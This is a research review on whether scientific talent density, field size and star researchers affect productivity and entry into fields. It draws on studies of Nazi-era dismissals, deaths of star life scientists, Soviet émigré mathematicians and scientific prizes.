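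Newer studies conflict on whether scientists produce more after moving. Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, followed 11,535 academics who changed American universities between 2011 and 2020. About 35% of moves were to a more prestigious tier and 20% to a less prestigious one. Only the top tier gained many more people than it lost. Yet the movers' publication output stayed within about 5% of what their earlier careers would have predicted, even when they moved up. Their citation impact did not improve overall, though they found new co-authors. Yan and Ni conclude that moves mostly redistribute the ability to do research.

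Their result covers academics at every level and gives little evidence of whether anyone was following a star. They also measure prestige partly by the moves themselves, since a university ranks highly if it receives people from other highly ranked universities. This makes upward movement less surprising, although their ranking is similar to a separate one based on where universities hire new academics from.

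By contrast, Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, find that institutions affect how much scientists produce, mainly through the people who work there, and that scientists lose the advantage when they leave. In an earlier draft, they attributed 20% to 25% of the effect to star researchers. If Chandra and Xu are right, moving a scientist to a stronger institution can increase total research output, and the zero-sum reading is too pessimistic.

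Even then, researchers moving between departments do not add anyone to the field. Those who followed stars to new universities were mostly evolutionary biologists already, and *How stars matter* could hardly have detected people who switched from other fields. It measures the quality of joiners by citations from four evolutionary biology journals, so an eminent chemist who took up evolution after meeting the star would have looked like a weak recruit unless evolutionary biologists had already cited their work.

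## Do researchers gain from strong colleagues nearby, or only gather around them?

After evolutionary biology departments hired a star, the average quality of the people who joined them rose by 64%, but the average output of researchers already there did not change. Strong researchers may therefore gather without making one another more productive. Ordinary moves are a poor test of this because strong researchers tend to end up in strong departments anyway. The dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany is a better test, since the government removed people for their ancestry or politics, not their research. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used the dismissals to study doctoral students, the professors who kept their posts, and whole departments up to 1980.

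### The dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, about two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. The law exempted people who had held their posts since 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. A second law ended these exemptions in 1935. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated. Of the few who stayed in Germany, most died in concentration camps or by suicide.

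In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) reports that 41 of Germany's 224 university mathematicians (18%) had been dismissed by the end of 1934. Those 41 had written 31% of the group's articles in leading journals between 1925 and 1932, and their articles had received 47% of the citations. Talent density therefore fell across German mathematics as a whole, but the effect varied widely between departments.

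| Mathematics department | Staff at the start of 1933 | Dismissed in 1933–34 | Average quality of staff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen | 17 | 10 | Fell by more than half |
| Leipzig | 8 | 2 | Fell by less than half |
| Aachen (technical university) | 7 | 3 | Rose |
| Hamburg | 8 | 0 | Unchanged |

Göttingen's mathematics department shrank, and its talent density fell. When the education minister asked David Hilbert, its most famous mathematician, how mathematics was doing there without its Jewish professors, Hilbert replied that there was really none any more. Aachen lost nearly half its mathematicians, but its density rose because those it lost had weaker records than those who stayed. Researchers can use these differences to estimate the effects of size and average quality separately, which is rarely possible when departments grow or shrink by choice.

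Universities also took years to fill the empty posts. Many dismissed professors hoped to return and kept their pension rights, and the German states did not want to pay a pension and a salary for the same chair.

### Effects on students and on professors

Waldinger's first study covers all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He compares students in departments that lost professors with students elsewhere, before and after 1933. The table shows his estimates of how much students gained when the average quality of their faculty, measured by citations, was one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical department is from the average.

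| Outcome | All students | Gain from better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Had at least one citation in their career | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Number of citations in their career | 11.2 | 6.3 |

These effects are large. Simply comparing good and bad departments could not have established them, because outstanding students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates. The estimates may still include effects other than those of good teaching. Losing a supervisor halfway through a dissertation harms a student however good the remaining staff are, and an eminent professor can help a former student get a chair without having taught them much.

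The professors who stayed were far less affected. In *Peer Effects in Science*, a draft of the paper he published in 2012, Waldinger (2008) used yearly records of every physicist, chemist and mathematician at 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. He separately estimated the effects of the number of colleagues and their average quality, using only changes caused by the dismissals. Neither had a detectable effect on how much the remaining professors published or how often others cited them. He also found no effect when he counted only colleagues with the same specialty, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department.

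Losing a co-author of average quality did reduce output, by 12.5% for a typical physicist and 16.5% for a typical chemist. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers for a similar test. Output fell only when the pair had published together in the previous four years. Some of the drop is the loss of joint papers, but professors who lost a very good co-author also published less outside that partnership, which is better evidence of a spillover.

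Most of these partners worked elsewhere. Only about 4% of the physicists' papers and 5% of the chemists' had a co-author on the staff of the same department. German scientists wrote to one another, went to conferences and changed universities fairly often, so their most useful colleagues were not necessarily in their own department.

Extra teaching after the dismissals is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect from local colleagues, because it would have reduced the remaining professors' output and made colleagues look more important than they were. Vacant professorships might have hidden the effect of losing colleagues by encouraging ambitious people to work harder, but Waldinger found that professors in affected departments were no more likely to get a chair than those elsewhere. A more serious limitation is that the data end in 1938, and five years may be too short to detect the effect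 of losing colleagues who would have suggested a new line of research.

### Departments that never recovered

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) shows that departments did not recover once they had filled their vacancies, even if their remaining professors were as productive as before. Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. Bombers could not aim accurately enough to hit a particular department, so chance largely determined which laboratories they destroyed.

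Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by a lasting 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by a temporary 0.05. Waldinger's 2012 draft of *Bombs, Brains, and Science* covers 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics in Germany and Austria at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. Bombed departments had caught up by 1961 and were doing slightly better than the others by 1970, perhaps because they had new buildings. Departments that lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Waldinger estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' papers in leading journals by about a third between 1933 and 1980, while bombing reduced those of the departments it hit by about 6% after 1944.

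The comparison somewhat understates the importance of buildings. Governments tried to rebuild damaged laboratories, while nobody made a similar effort to replace the lost scientists, and a chemistry department without a building could borrow rooms from the physicists. When Waldinger measured damage across all of a university's science buildings, the estimated short-term loss doubled to about 0.11 standard deviations. A particle accelerator would also be harder to replace than most equipment of the 1930s. But none of this explains why the effects of losing scientists lasted so long.

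An average department had about ten scientists, so a 10% loss was roughly one person. The dismissed mathematicians were 43 on average in 1933 and would have been about 90 in 1980, so the gap in output by then cannot consist of papers they would have written themselves. Department size cannot fully explain the gap either, because the affected departments remained smaller until 1970 but had regained their numbers by 1980, when their output had still not recovered.

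The lasting change was in whom departments hired. For each scientist a department had lost, the average quality of its later recruits was 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations lower, and this was still true in 1980. The quality of recruits fell further when the department had lost someone very good. In total, losing a scientist in the top 5% reduced output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the long run, compared with about 0.2 for losing any scientist. Stars published more than others, but retirement would have removed that difference by 1980.

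Waldinger concludes that stars matter so much because they attract other successful scientists. His example is Göttingen, where Hilbert helped bring in the theoretical physicist Max Born, who then used his influence to bring in the experimental physicist James Franck. Born and Franck both won Nobel Prizes, and Göttingen lost both men in 1933. But in this example two eminent men used their influence to get others appointed, which is not quite the same as applicants choosing a department because a star works there.

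Another explanation is that departments hired their own students. Almost 20% of the German mathematicians who earned doctorates between 1912 and 1940 and later found university posts in the country returned to the university that had trained them. Waldinger's first study shows that the dismissals made a department's students weaker, so a department that hired its own graduates would have ended up with weaker staff even if no applicant cared who worked there. He acknowledges that this contributed to the fall in recruitment, but his estimates do not separate the effect of worse training from that of departments' weaker appeal to applicants.

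Either explanation suggests that the quality of a department's researchers is harder to restore than their number. This is some evidence that talent density matters more than size in keeping a department good, though the number of stars, rather than density, could be what matters.

### Losing a star who worked elsewhere

The deaths of leading scientists allow a similar test in modern biomedical research. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. All were in about the top 5% of their field by funding, citations, patents or honours. The researchers identified 5,267 of the stars' co-authors and matched 5,064 of them with similar people whose star collaborators were still alive.

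After the star died, the co-authors' output, adjusted for the standing of the journals, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The decline became clear only after three or four years. Unfinished joint projects do not explain most of it, because the average co-author had last published with the star more than nine years before the death. Co-authors' output also did not fall more when the star had connections to the panels that award federal grants, which suggests that they had lost something other than help with funding.

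About 12% of the co-authors worked at the same institution as the star, and their output fell no more than that of co-authors elsewhere. But the study's estimates imply that output fell by about 17% for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and by about 6% for the rest. As in the German study, working with someone on related problems mattered, wherever that person was.

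The result for local co-authors is somewhat uncertain because, as Azoulay and colleagues point out, a university may give them money or laboratory space after the star dies, which could hide a real loss. The sample also includes only people who had written with the star, so it cannot show what happened to everyone else in the department. Scientists outside the star's circle published more in the star's area after the death, so harm to co-authors does not necessarily mean that the field suffers.

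### Inventors in large technology clusters

In industrial research, by contrast, inventors produced more and better patents when they moved to a larger cluster. Enrico Moretti found this in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), which used patents to follow about 110,000 inventors in the United States and treated everyone patenting in the same field and city as one cluster. A cluster 10% larger was associated with about 0.7% more patents per inventor. At that rate, a cluster ten times larger would raise an inventor's output by about a sixth.

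People may move because their careers are already going well, so Moretti also looked at Rochester, New York, where the decline of the photography company Kodak roughly halved the local cluster. Inventors there who worked outside photography for other companies produced about a fifth fewer patents than one would expect from inventors in other cities. They had not moved, and digital cameras had not made their work obsolete. But this drop is about four times what his general estimate predicts for a halved cluster, so the city's wider economic troubles may have contributed.

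This is evidence for size, since Moretti counts inventors and does not measure their average quality. It does not necessarily contradict Waldinger. Inventors who move to a large cluster have a choice of employers, suppliers and investors, and may find a company that better suits their skills, but a mathematician at Göttingen needed little of that. A new academic discipline is probably more like mathematics than semiconductor manufacturing in this respect, unless its research requires expensive equipment or large teams.

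### When the gain disappears and the stars stay

Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?*, estimated how much working at a top-25 university raised the output of economics and finance professors, apart from how productive they already were. They found a benefit in the 1970s, a smaller one in the 1980s and none in the 1990s. Yet the best economists still gathered at elite departments, which suggests that they did not come only to publish more.

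In the 2006 version of the study, the researchers attribute the decline to physical proximity to productive colleagues becoming less important. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary (2006) links this to improvements in information technology. An economist who can exchange drafts by email with the best person in the field has less need to work nearby.

The same version reports that salaries rose most where the benefit of nearby colleagues had fallen most. While that benefit existed only on campus, a university could offer good colleagues in place of some salary, much as Stern's biologists accepted lower pay for a better research environment. Once professors could get the benefit anywhere, the university had to pay them more to stay. Higher pay may therefore explain some of the continued gathering, which would then be weak evidence that economists still wanted to be near one another.

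Evolutionary biology changed differently, with output becoming less concentrated in the top departments. Agrawal and colleagues followed 255 institutions that published in the subject every year from 1980 to 2008. The top fifth of departments produced 75% of all papers, weighted by citations, in 1980 but 60% in 2000. Their share of papers without the weighting fell from 60% to 50%. The trend may have reversed after 2000. Among individual scientists, however, stars produced a growing share of the output.

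Collaboration could explain both changes. Stars know more people they might work with, partly because they have more former students, so they gain most when distance stops being an obstacle. Some of those partners work at lower-ranked universities, which then share the credit. Agrawal and colleagues found that collaboration had become more common and that partners were further apart, both in distance and in institutional rank. Their main measure may exaggerate the role of stars because it gives every author full credit for a joint paper, but they report similar results when they divide the credit. They do not claim to have shown that collaboration caused the changes.

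The best evolutionary biologists also became somewhat less concentrated at the top-ranked departments. Density can therefore move in opposite directions within a department and within a field. A discipline could come to depend more on a few stars while those stars work further apart.

### Why gather at all?

Remote collaboration explains why having good colleagues nearby might matter less than it once did, but not why researchers still gather. Email cannot be the whole reason for the missing benefit, because Waldinger found none among German professors in the 1930s. Economists at elite universities in the 1970s may have benefited when those professors did not because they depended more on their own departments. The benefit of an elite university in the 1970s may also have come partly from things other than colleagues, although Kim and colleagues attribute its decline to colleagues in particular.

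Students are a more convincing reason to gather. Good faculty greatly improved the careers of doctoral students in Germany, and the strongest students were willing to change universities to find them. A professor who wants excellent students therefore has reason to work where other excellent professors already attract them. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests that local conditions matter most to young researchers because they do not yet have a professional network elsewhere. A dense group may therefore help a new discipline more by training its second generation than by improving its founders' work.

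Reputation could also keep researchers in a cluster after its practical benefits have gone. Applicants, funders and hiring committees would still treat an elite department as a sign of quality, and anyone who left would give up that advantage. This explanation fits the economists better than the German departments, because hardly anyone applying for a post in 1980 would have judged a department by the people it employed in 1932. The German departments' long decline more likely happened because each weaker generation trained or attracted the next.

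Star researchers, who have less need of a department's reputation, may simply enjoy the company of strong colleagues. The elite life scientists who moved to institutions with stronger peers may have wanted better conversation, better students or more papers, and we can't tell which from their moves alone.

Recent work makes it harder to conclude that colleagues have no effect on output. Chandra and Xu found that scientists lose the advantage of a strong institution when they leave it. Sorting alone can't easily explain this, since the scientist is the same person before and after the move. The finding also conflicts with the idea that technology has made location unimportant everywhere. It and the result for German mathematicians could both be right if the benefit of colleagues depends on how a subject is organised. Only about 11% of the mathematicians' papers had more than one author, so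 a professor's students and colleagues could help without adding papers to that professor's record. In a modern laboratory, students and junior staff do much of the work that appears under a senior scientist's name, so a place that attracts good ones will make the senior scientist look more productive.

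## Do leading figures in a field draw outsiders in or keep them out?

A star can make a department more attractive to researchers while making the field less attractive to outsiders. A researcher who changes departments can keep the same subject, but one who enters a new field has to give up an existing specialty and may then compete with the star for credit. The best evidence on how outsiders respond comes from studies of the deaths of leading life scientists and the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States.

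### What happened to subfields after a star died

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The title refers to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The 452 came from a pool of 12,935 eminent life scientists, about 5% of the profession, and died at an average age of 61. About 40% of the deaths were sudden, and most of the others followed a long illness.

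The researchers wanted to identify everyone who worked on a star's subject, including people who had never met or cited the star. They used PubMed, a database of biomedical research whose software finds similar articles by comparing the words in titles and abstracts and the subject headings that professional indexers assign. In the life sciences, the last-named author usually heads the laboratory, so the researchers took each article on which the star was last author in the five years before death and treated the articles similar to it as one subfield.

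Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, was the last author of 12 articles in his final five years, each of which defines a subfield. For one of them, about how budding yeast forms spores, PubMed returned 72 related articles. Such subfields are very narrow, with an average of 76 articles when the star died, and half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no articles.

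To find comparison subfields, the researchers looked for articles from the same journal and year with a last author who was a star and still alive. The articles had to have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars' ages could differ by no more than five years. One match for the yeast article was a paper on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matching produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. Publication trends in the two groups were similar before the deaths, even though the researchers had not matched on them.

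After a star died, former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield and everyone else published 8.6% more, relative to the comparison group. For every 100 papers that would otherwise have appeared, co-authors' papers fell from about 11 to 9, while other people's rose from about 89 to 97. The total rose by about 5%, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. These counts exclude the star's own papers. Federal research grants followed a similar pattern.

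Because the subfields were built around recent papers, activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined. The number of papers by other people fell more slowly in subfields where the star had died, but it did not surge after the death.

Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though few were just starting their careers. The star's established rivals contributed much less of the increase. The newcomers also did some of the best work. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the most-cited 1% for their year rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom three-quarters showed no detectable change. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but used more recent ideas, often from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that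 cited at least some of its earlier work did not increase.

If talent density attracted outsiders, fewer should have come after the star's death lowered it. This is strong evidence that a leading figure can keep outsiders away, but weaker evidence about top researchers in particular. The main results do not separate newcomers who were already stars from the rest, and a highly cited paper need not have an eminent author.

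### Why outsiders had stayed away

Few of the 452 stars were in a position to use power over grants or journals to keep rivals out. In the five years before they died, only three sat on the panels that review applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to discourage people.

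The deaths of the most eminent stars had the largest effects. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median star, and by a statistically insignificant 4% otherwise. When the stars were divided by NIH funding instead, the increase was 18% for the better-funded stars and 1% for the rest. The increase was also larger in subfields where the star had written a larger share of the papers.

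Another possible explanation is that a star's death frees up grants and journal pages, with the best-funded stars freeing up the most. This may account for part of the increase. But established rivals would have been well placed to take over those resources, and most of the growth came from people new to the subfield. The freed resources also don't explain why the newcomers used different ideas.

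Some barriers can outlast the star. The researchers looked for them in the subfields of the more highly cited stars. They split these subfields into those with low and high values on six measures.

| Possible barrier | How the study measured it | Rise in papers by non-collaborators, low values | Rise, high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ideas | Similarity between the star's article and the 25th most similar article | 22% | 7% |
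| Shared ideas | Share of references that were to the same subfield | 17% | 10% |
| Close-knit authors | How often two people who had both written with a third had also written together | 14% | 7% |
| Influence over journals | Editorials written by the star's co-authors | 16% | 9% |
| Influence over grants | Number of the star's co-authors on NIH review panels | 14% | −8% |
| Share of funding | Share of the subfield's NIH funding that went to the star's co-authors | 19% | 9% |

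The researchers used editorials because they had no complete records of who sat on editorial boards. Every star in the sample who had written at least five editorials had also been an editor, so the substitute seems reasonable.

All six comparisons suggest that barriers reduce entry, but several differences could be due to chance. The measures also overlap, since a close-knit group of co-authors may well hold much of the funding. The 8% fall is especially uncertain because only about 9% of the subfields were in the high group for review panels. Azoulay and colleagues treat these results as correlations because subfields do not become close-knit at random, even though the timing of a death may be close to random.

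### Stars may still help a field

Azoulay and colleagues think a star's "net contribution to society is likely positive". The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The subfields that gained most had also been losing momentum before the star died, and a scientist's last years may not represent a whole career.

They also suggest that control by a few people may help a new field. Researchers can make steady progress if they share assumptions and methods, and the chance to shape a field may persuade someone to take the risk of starting one. The study could not test this because every subfield in it already had a star. It compares a star's continued presence with the star's absence, so it would miss any outsiders the star had attracted years earlier. A star could plausibly bring people into a field at first and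 discourage them later.

The stars who died youngest accounted for most of this effect, and the deaths of older stars made little difference.

### American mathematicians moved away from the émigrés' fields

The collapse of the Soviet Union brought strong researchers into American mathematics. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received large numbers of émigrés. They attribute this to diminishing returns, where each additional researcher in a field has less to gain from working there.

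The Americans had good reasons to stay. In an earlier study, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran quote the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years. Diaconis had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. After 1990, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled.

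Americans therefore valued Soviet ideas but still moved away from the émigrés' fields. They could do both because a mathematician can use a theorem from another field without competing for jobs there.

### Why a fixed number of jobs and journal pages matters

Suppose a field's journals have room for 100 papers a year, and existing members write all of them. If five strong newcomers arrive and publish four papers each, only 80 places are left for the existing members. This is true even if the newcomers' ideas improve everyone's work, because the journals still have room for only 100 papers. If the journals expanded to 120 papers, the existing members could publish as much as before and still benefit from the new ideas. The same applies to jobs.

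American mathematics was close to the first case. From 1990–91 to 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in departments that trained PhD students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147. At the 82 strongest institutions, it fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Arthur Jaffe, the chair of Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American mathematics, and all of them refused. Meanwhile, people from the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe made up 13% of newly hired mathematics faculty in 1991–92.

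Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's pre-1990 papers matched the fields Soviet mathematicians specialised in. They estimate that a mathematician whose work matched perfectly published 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose work was unrelated. That is about a third of the American average of 6.8. But hardly anyone's work matched perfectly. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation was 0.63, which implies a loss of about 1.4 papers.

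Younger mathematicians suffered most. In the first ten years of a career, someone whose research interests matched perfectly was about three times as likely to stop publishing in any given year as someone with unrelated interests. The estimated effect was much smaller for more experienced mathematicians. Mathematicians who had first published after 1980 were also about 10 percentage points more likely to change institution if their department later hired an émigré, but their older colleagues were not. Those who left such departments tended to go to universities that produced far less mathematics. Some departments may have hired an émigré because a junior colleague had already left, so the émigrés may not have caused all these moves.

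The quarter of Americans whose interests were closest to the Soviets' also wrote about 18% fewer papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth for their year. Those who wrote papers with an émigré seem to have avoided this loss, but even working directly with such strong newcomers brought no visible increase in top papers, which matters for a field that hopes to attract stars.

Borjas and Doran used American mathematicians' earlier careers to predict that they would publish about 9,480 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published about 8,870, and the émigrés added about 370, which brought the total close to the prediction. The émigrés' papers had largely replaced American ones. Counting papers is a poor way to detect spillovers when journal space is fixed, so Borjas and Doran also examined citations. These were slightly higher than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

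Comparisons between countries suggest that competition for both jobs and journal space mattered. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, mathematicians whose interests matched the Soviets' lost more output where more émigrés had settled. They also lost more where local mathematicians published in the same journals as foreigners. Ten countries are too few to settle the question, but competition for local jobs alone would not explain the second result.

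Doctoral students with an émigré supervisor later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than those with an American one, though the émigrés may have attracted better students. Students of Americans who did Soviet-style research fared worse after 1992, and because they far outnumbered the émigrés' students, Borjas and Doran estimate that students lost slightly on average. A star can therefore help their own students while making the field less rewarding for others.

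The émigrés were also unusually strong competitors. Between 1992 and 2008, those in the United States published about 27 papers each, four times the American average. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the study counts only émigrés who published after 1992, while many of the Americans had stopped publishing by then. But if places are scarce, five strong newcomers will leave less room for others than five average ones. A high density of talent can therefore deter people from entering a field even if everyone admires the work.

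### Would a new field react in the same way?

Both sets of results come from mature subjects with recognised leaders and limited places. A new discipline may have no established authority for an outsider to challenge. Its funders may also create posts as good people arrive, so newcomers would not have to displace anyone. Strong colleagues would then be much less of a threat, and the chance to learn from them might be enough to attract people. Neither study tested these conditions.

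The Soviet influx was also sudden, so universities had no time to prepare. A field that grows over ten years has more opportunity to raise money and create jobs. But in mathematics, the estimated losses were at least as large 10 to 15 years after the émigrés arrived as they had been at first. Borjas and Doran point out that academics who stop publishing for a few years rarely manage to return.

A new field can have its own shortages. It may have few senior posts, and interest may grow faster than funding. Borjas and Doran note that scientists can absorb only so much new work. An influx of excellent papers may therefore leave reasonably good ones unread, and more journals would not solve that problem.

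Small groups can also become close-knit quickly. If ten founders have all written papers with one another, their field gets the highest possible score on Azoulay and colleagues' measure of how close-knit its authors are. It may also score highly on shared ideas, since people who start a field together often agree about its questions and methods. Founders who admit only a few chosen people could therefore create the same conditions that were associated with lower entry in the life sciences, long before the field has an old guard. This risk is plausible but not established, since a group of ten may be close-knit only because its members have no one else to work with.

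Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to subjects organised in other ways. They expect insiders to keep control more easily where research needs expensive shared equipment, and suggest that newcomers may enter more easily where people work alone or in very small groups. The experience of American mathematicians shows that competition can still be severe in a subject with small teams and little equipment if the number of jobs does not grow.

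How outsiders respond to a star in a new field may therefore depend on how the star affects the number of jobs open to them. A star who brings money for a new institute with twenty posts makes it easier for others to enter, but taking the field's only professorship makes it harder.

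## Do top researchers move towards topics that are growing?

Growth is different from size. A topic that goes from 50 researchers to 100 has doubled, while one that goes from 5,000 to 5,500 has gained ten times as many people but grown by only 10%. A growing topic may attract ambitious researchers even if it is small, because newcomers can find jobs without displacing anyone and the easiest discoveries may still be available. Testing whether leading researchers respond to growth requires knowing why the topic started growing, and prizes are useful for this because they have a date.

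### What happens to a topic after a prize

Jin and colleagues studied 405 scientific prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each award to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, and kept the 11,539 topics for which they could find a good comparison. For each, they chose five other topics from the same discipline that had grown almost identically in the ten years before the prize on six measures, including the numbers of papers, new researchers and stars (here the top 5% by citations).

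The winning topics began to pull ahead a year after the prize. After five years they led by 17% to 30%, depending on the measure, and after ten years by 25% to 55%.

| Measure | What it counts each year | Lead over matched topics after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Papers on the topic | 40% |
| Citations | Citations to the topic | 33% |
| Continuing researchers | People still publishing on the topic | 55% |
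| Entrants | People publishing on the topic for the first time | 37% |
| Stars | Everyone working on the topic who is a star in the discipline | 47% |

These differences are large, but they are averages. About 60% of winning topics grew more than their own five matches, compared with about half expected by chance, so a prize is a poor guide to what will happen to any one topic.

Jin and colleagues checked whether money explained the faster growth, using 2,853 prizewinning topics with NIH grants. Before the prize, these topics had received no more NIH funding than their matches, and their funding stayed flat afterwards, yet they still grew faster. This makes grants an unlikely explanation in medical research, but it doesn't rule out money from universities, companies or other funders, or funding in other subjects.

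Growth was larger when the prize was specific to one discipline, came with money or rewarded recent work. Recency mattered most. Jin and colleagues measured it as the time between the winner's first publication on the topic and the prize.

### Did the prize cause the growth?

Jin and colleagues describe the link between prizes and growth as non-causal. The experts on prize committees may notice that a topic is about to grow quickly before its publication record shows it. Committees that reward recent work seem especially likely to pick such topics, so the stronger result for recent work is equally consistent with this explanation and with an effect of the prize.

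The way the study links prizes to topics adds some doubt, because it includes about four topics for every award, and many may have little to do with the work the committee honoured.

Other sources are less cautious. Brian Uzzi, one of the researchers, told Physics World (*Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*) that the team had found no evidence that money drives science and that "it is a prize that has that effect". *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025) reports that prizes "boost the growth" of topics.

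The increase in stars also doesn't exactly measure how many moved in, because the count includes stars who were already working on the topic and stayed. It may include people who became stars while working on it, since citations to the topic rose by a third more than expected.

### Did talent density rise?

Stars increased by 47% and entrants by 37%, but this doesn't show that talent density rose, because the first figure covers all the stars working on a topic and the second covers only a single year's arrivals. If a topic has 100 researchers, 10 of them new that year, four more arrivals would raise the number of entrants by 40% but the size of the topic by only 4%.

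If the number of continuing researchers increased by 55% and the number of entrants by 37%, the total number of researchers rose by between 37% and 55%. A 47% increase in stars would then leave the density of stars between about 5% lower and 7% higher than in the matched topics. This is only a rough estimate, because the percentages are averages over thousands of topics of different sizes, but it suggests that the winning topics gained stars and ordinary researchers at similar rates.

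### A signal that a topic is worth studying

A prize does not immediately change how many people work on a topic or how good they are. If the prize attracts researchers, the first to arrive are responding to something other than talent density or field size. Most likely, they are responding to the news that respected judges think the topic matters, which everyone hears at about the same time.

A prize could also discourage scientists from entering a topic. Jin and colleagues discuss the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's argument that scientists may take a prize as a sign that the best opportunities for recognition have gone. Prizewinners tend to move to new topics after winning. Winning topics grow on average, which counts against this argument, though it may hold for prizes that reward old work. Uzzi told Physics World that a prize for recent research makes people expect a boom, while one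 for work done ten years earlier may lead them to think that the extraordinary opportunities have already been taken.

If researchers join because they expect a boom, they are partly responding to the size they think the topic will reach. A prize could then prompt others to join, like the first rioter in Granovetter's model of crowds, but with everyone able to see it. The later growth is even harder to interpret, because by the fifth year a winning topic already has more star researchers and more people overall than the topics it was matched with. Newcomers might be responding to either of those instead of the prize.

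Promise alone may not draw researchers to a topic. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that researchers neglect even highly promising human genes that they could study with existing technology. Its suggested reasons include how much is already known about a gene, the supply of laboratory materials, grants and the career prospects of junior researchers. Most of these favour topics that many people already study.

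### Do large fields attract more work?

Wei, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Do scientists trace hot topics?*, tested more directly whether a field's size attracts researchers. They used 315,082 papers published in the American Physical Society's Physical Review journals between 1976 and 2009, which a standard classification divides into 5,472 fields. They call a field "hot" if it has many papers, whether or not it is growing. A later study, *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly* (2016), more clearly calls such topics "large" and keeps "hot" for emerging ones.

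Wei and colleagues assumed that a field with k papers attracts new ones in proportion to k^α. Size makes no difference if α is 0, while a field ten times larger gets ten times as many new papers if α is 1. Their estimates of α for different years ranged from 0.52 to 0.87.

With α at 0.7, a field ten times larger gets about five times as many new papers. If a field of 100 papers gained 20 in a year, a field of 1,000 would gain about 100. The larger field would therefore grow by about 10%, compared with 20% for the smaller one.

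This is weak evidence about where researchers choose to go. A large field already has more people, who would keep publishing there even if nobody new joined. The analysis also covers all authors, not just eminent ones. Wei and colleagues suggested checking whether papers that later won a Nobel Prize or another major award had appeared in large fields. That would have been closer to the present question, but they did not do it.

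A field's size may also matter less than it seems once someone has joined. *Modular versus Hierarchical* (2025), a study of collaboration in mathematics, describes popular topics as sets of separate communities, where a newcomer has to find a place in one of them. Niche topics offer more direct access to the central experts. A mathematician who enters a popular topic may therefore end up in a group no larger than a small field.

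### Safe choices, risky choices and prizewinners

Most researchers stay close to what their colleagues already know. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013; early version of a 2015 article) measured this in biomedical chemistry. It used the abstracts of about 6.5 million articles and treated two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same abstract. Between 1983 and 2008, 86% of the links in new articles repeated known ones, 12% joined known chemicals for the first time, and 2% involved a new chemical. These proportions hardly changed, although the number of unexplored links grew far faster than the number of known ones.

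Caution makes sense for researchers who need a steady publication record. Articles with only known links received 8.4 citations on average, those with a new link 11.0, and those with a new chemical 12.9. To earn as many citations on average as a project with only known links, a project with a new link would have to be published at least 76% as often, and one with a new chemical at least 65% as often. Foster and colleagues think the real rates are probably lower than these, but nobody can check this from published articles because failed projects don't appear in them.

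Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry took more risks than other scientists, introducing new chemicals more often. Winners of the most prestigious prizes also reported more new links between chemicals, mainly within the same cluster of related substances. Foster and colleagues suggest that such links are likely to attract attention from the community that already studies the cluster. If so, elite scientists look for new questions but prefer an established audience for the answers. It is unclear whether risky work won these scientists their prizes or a secure position let them take risks.

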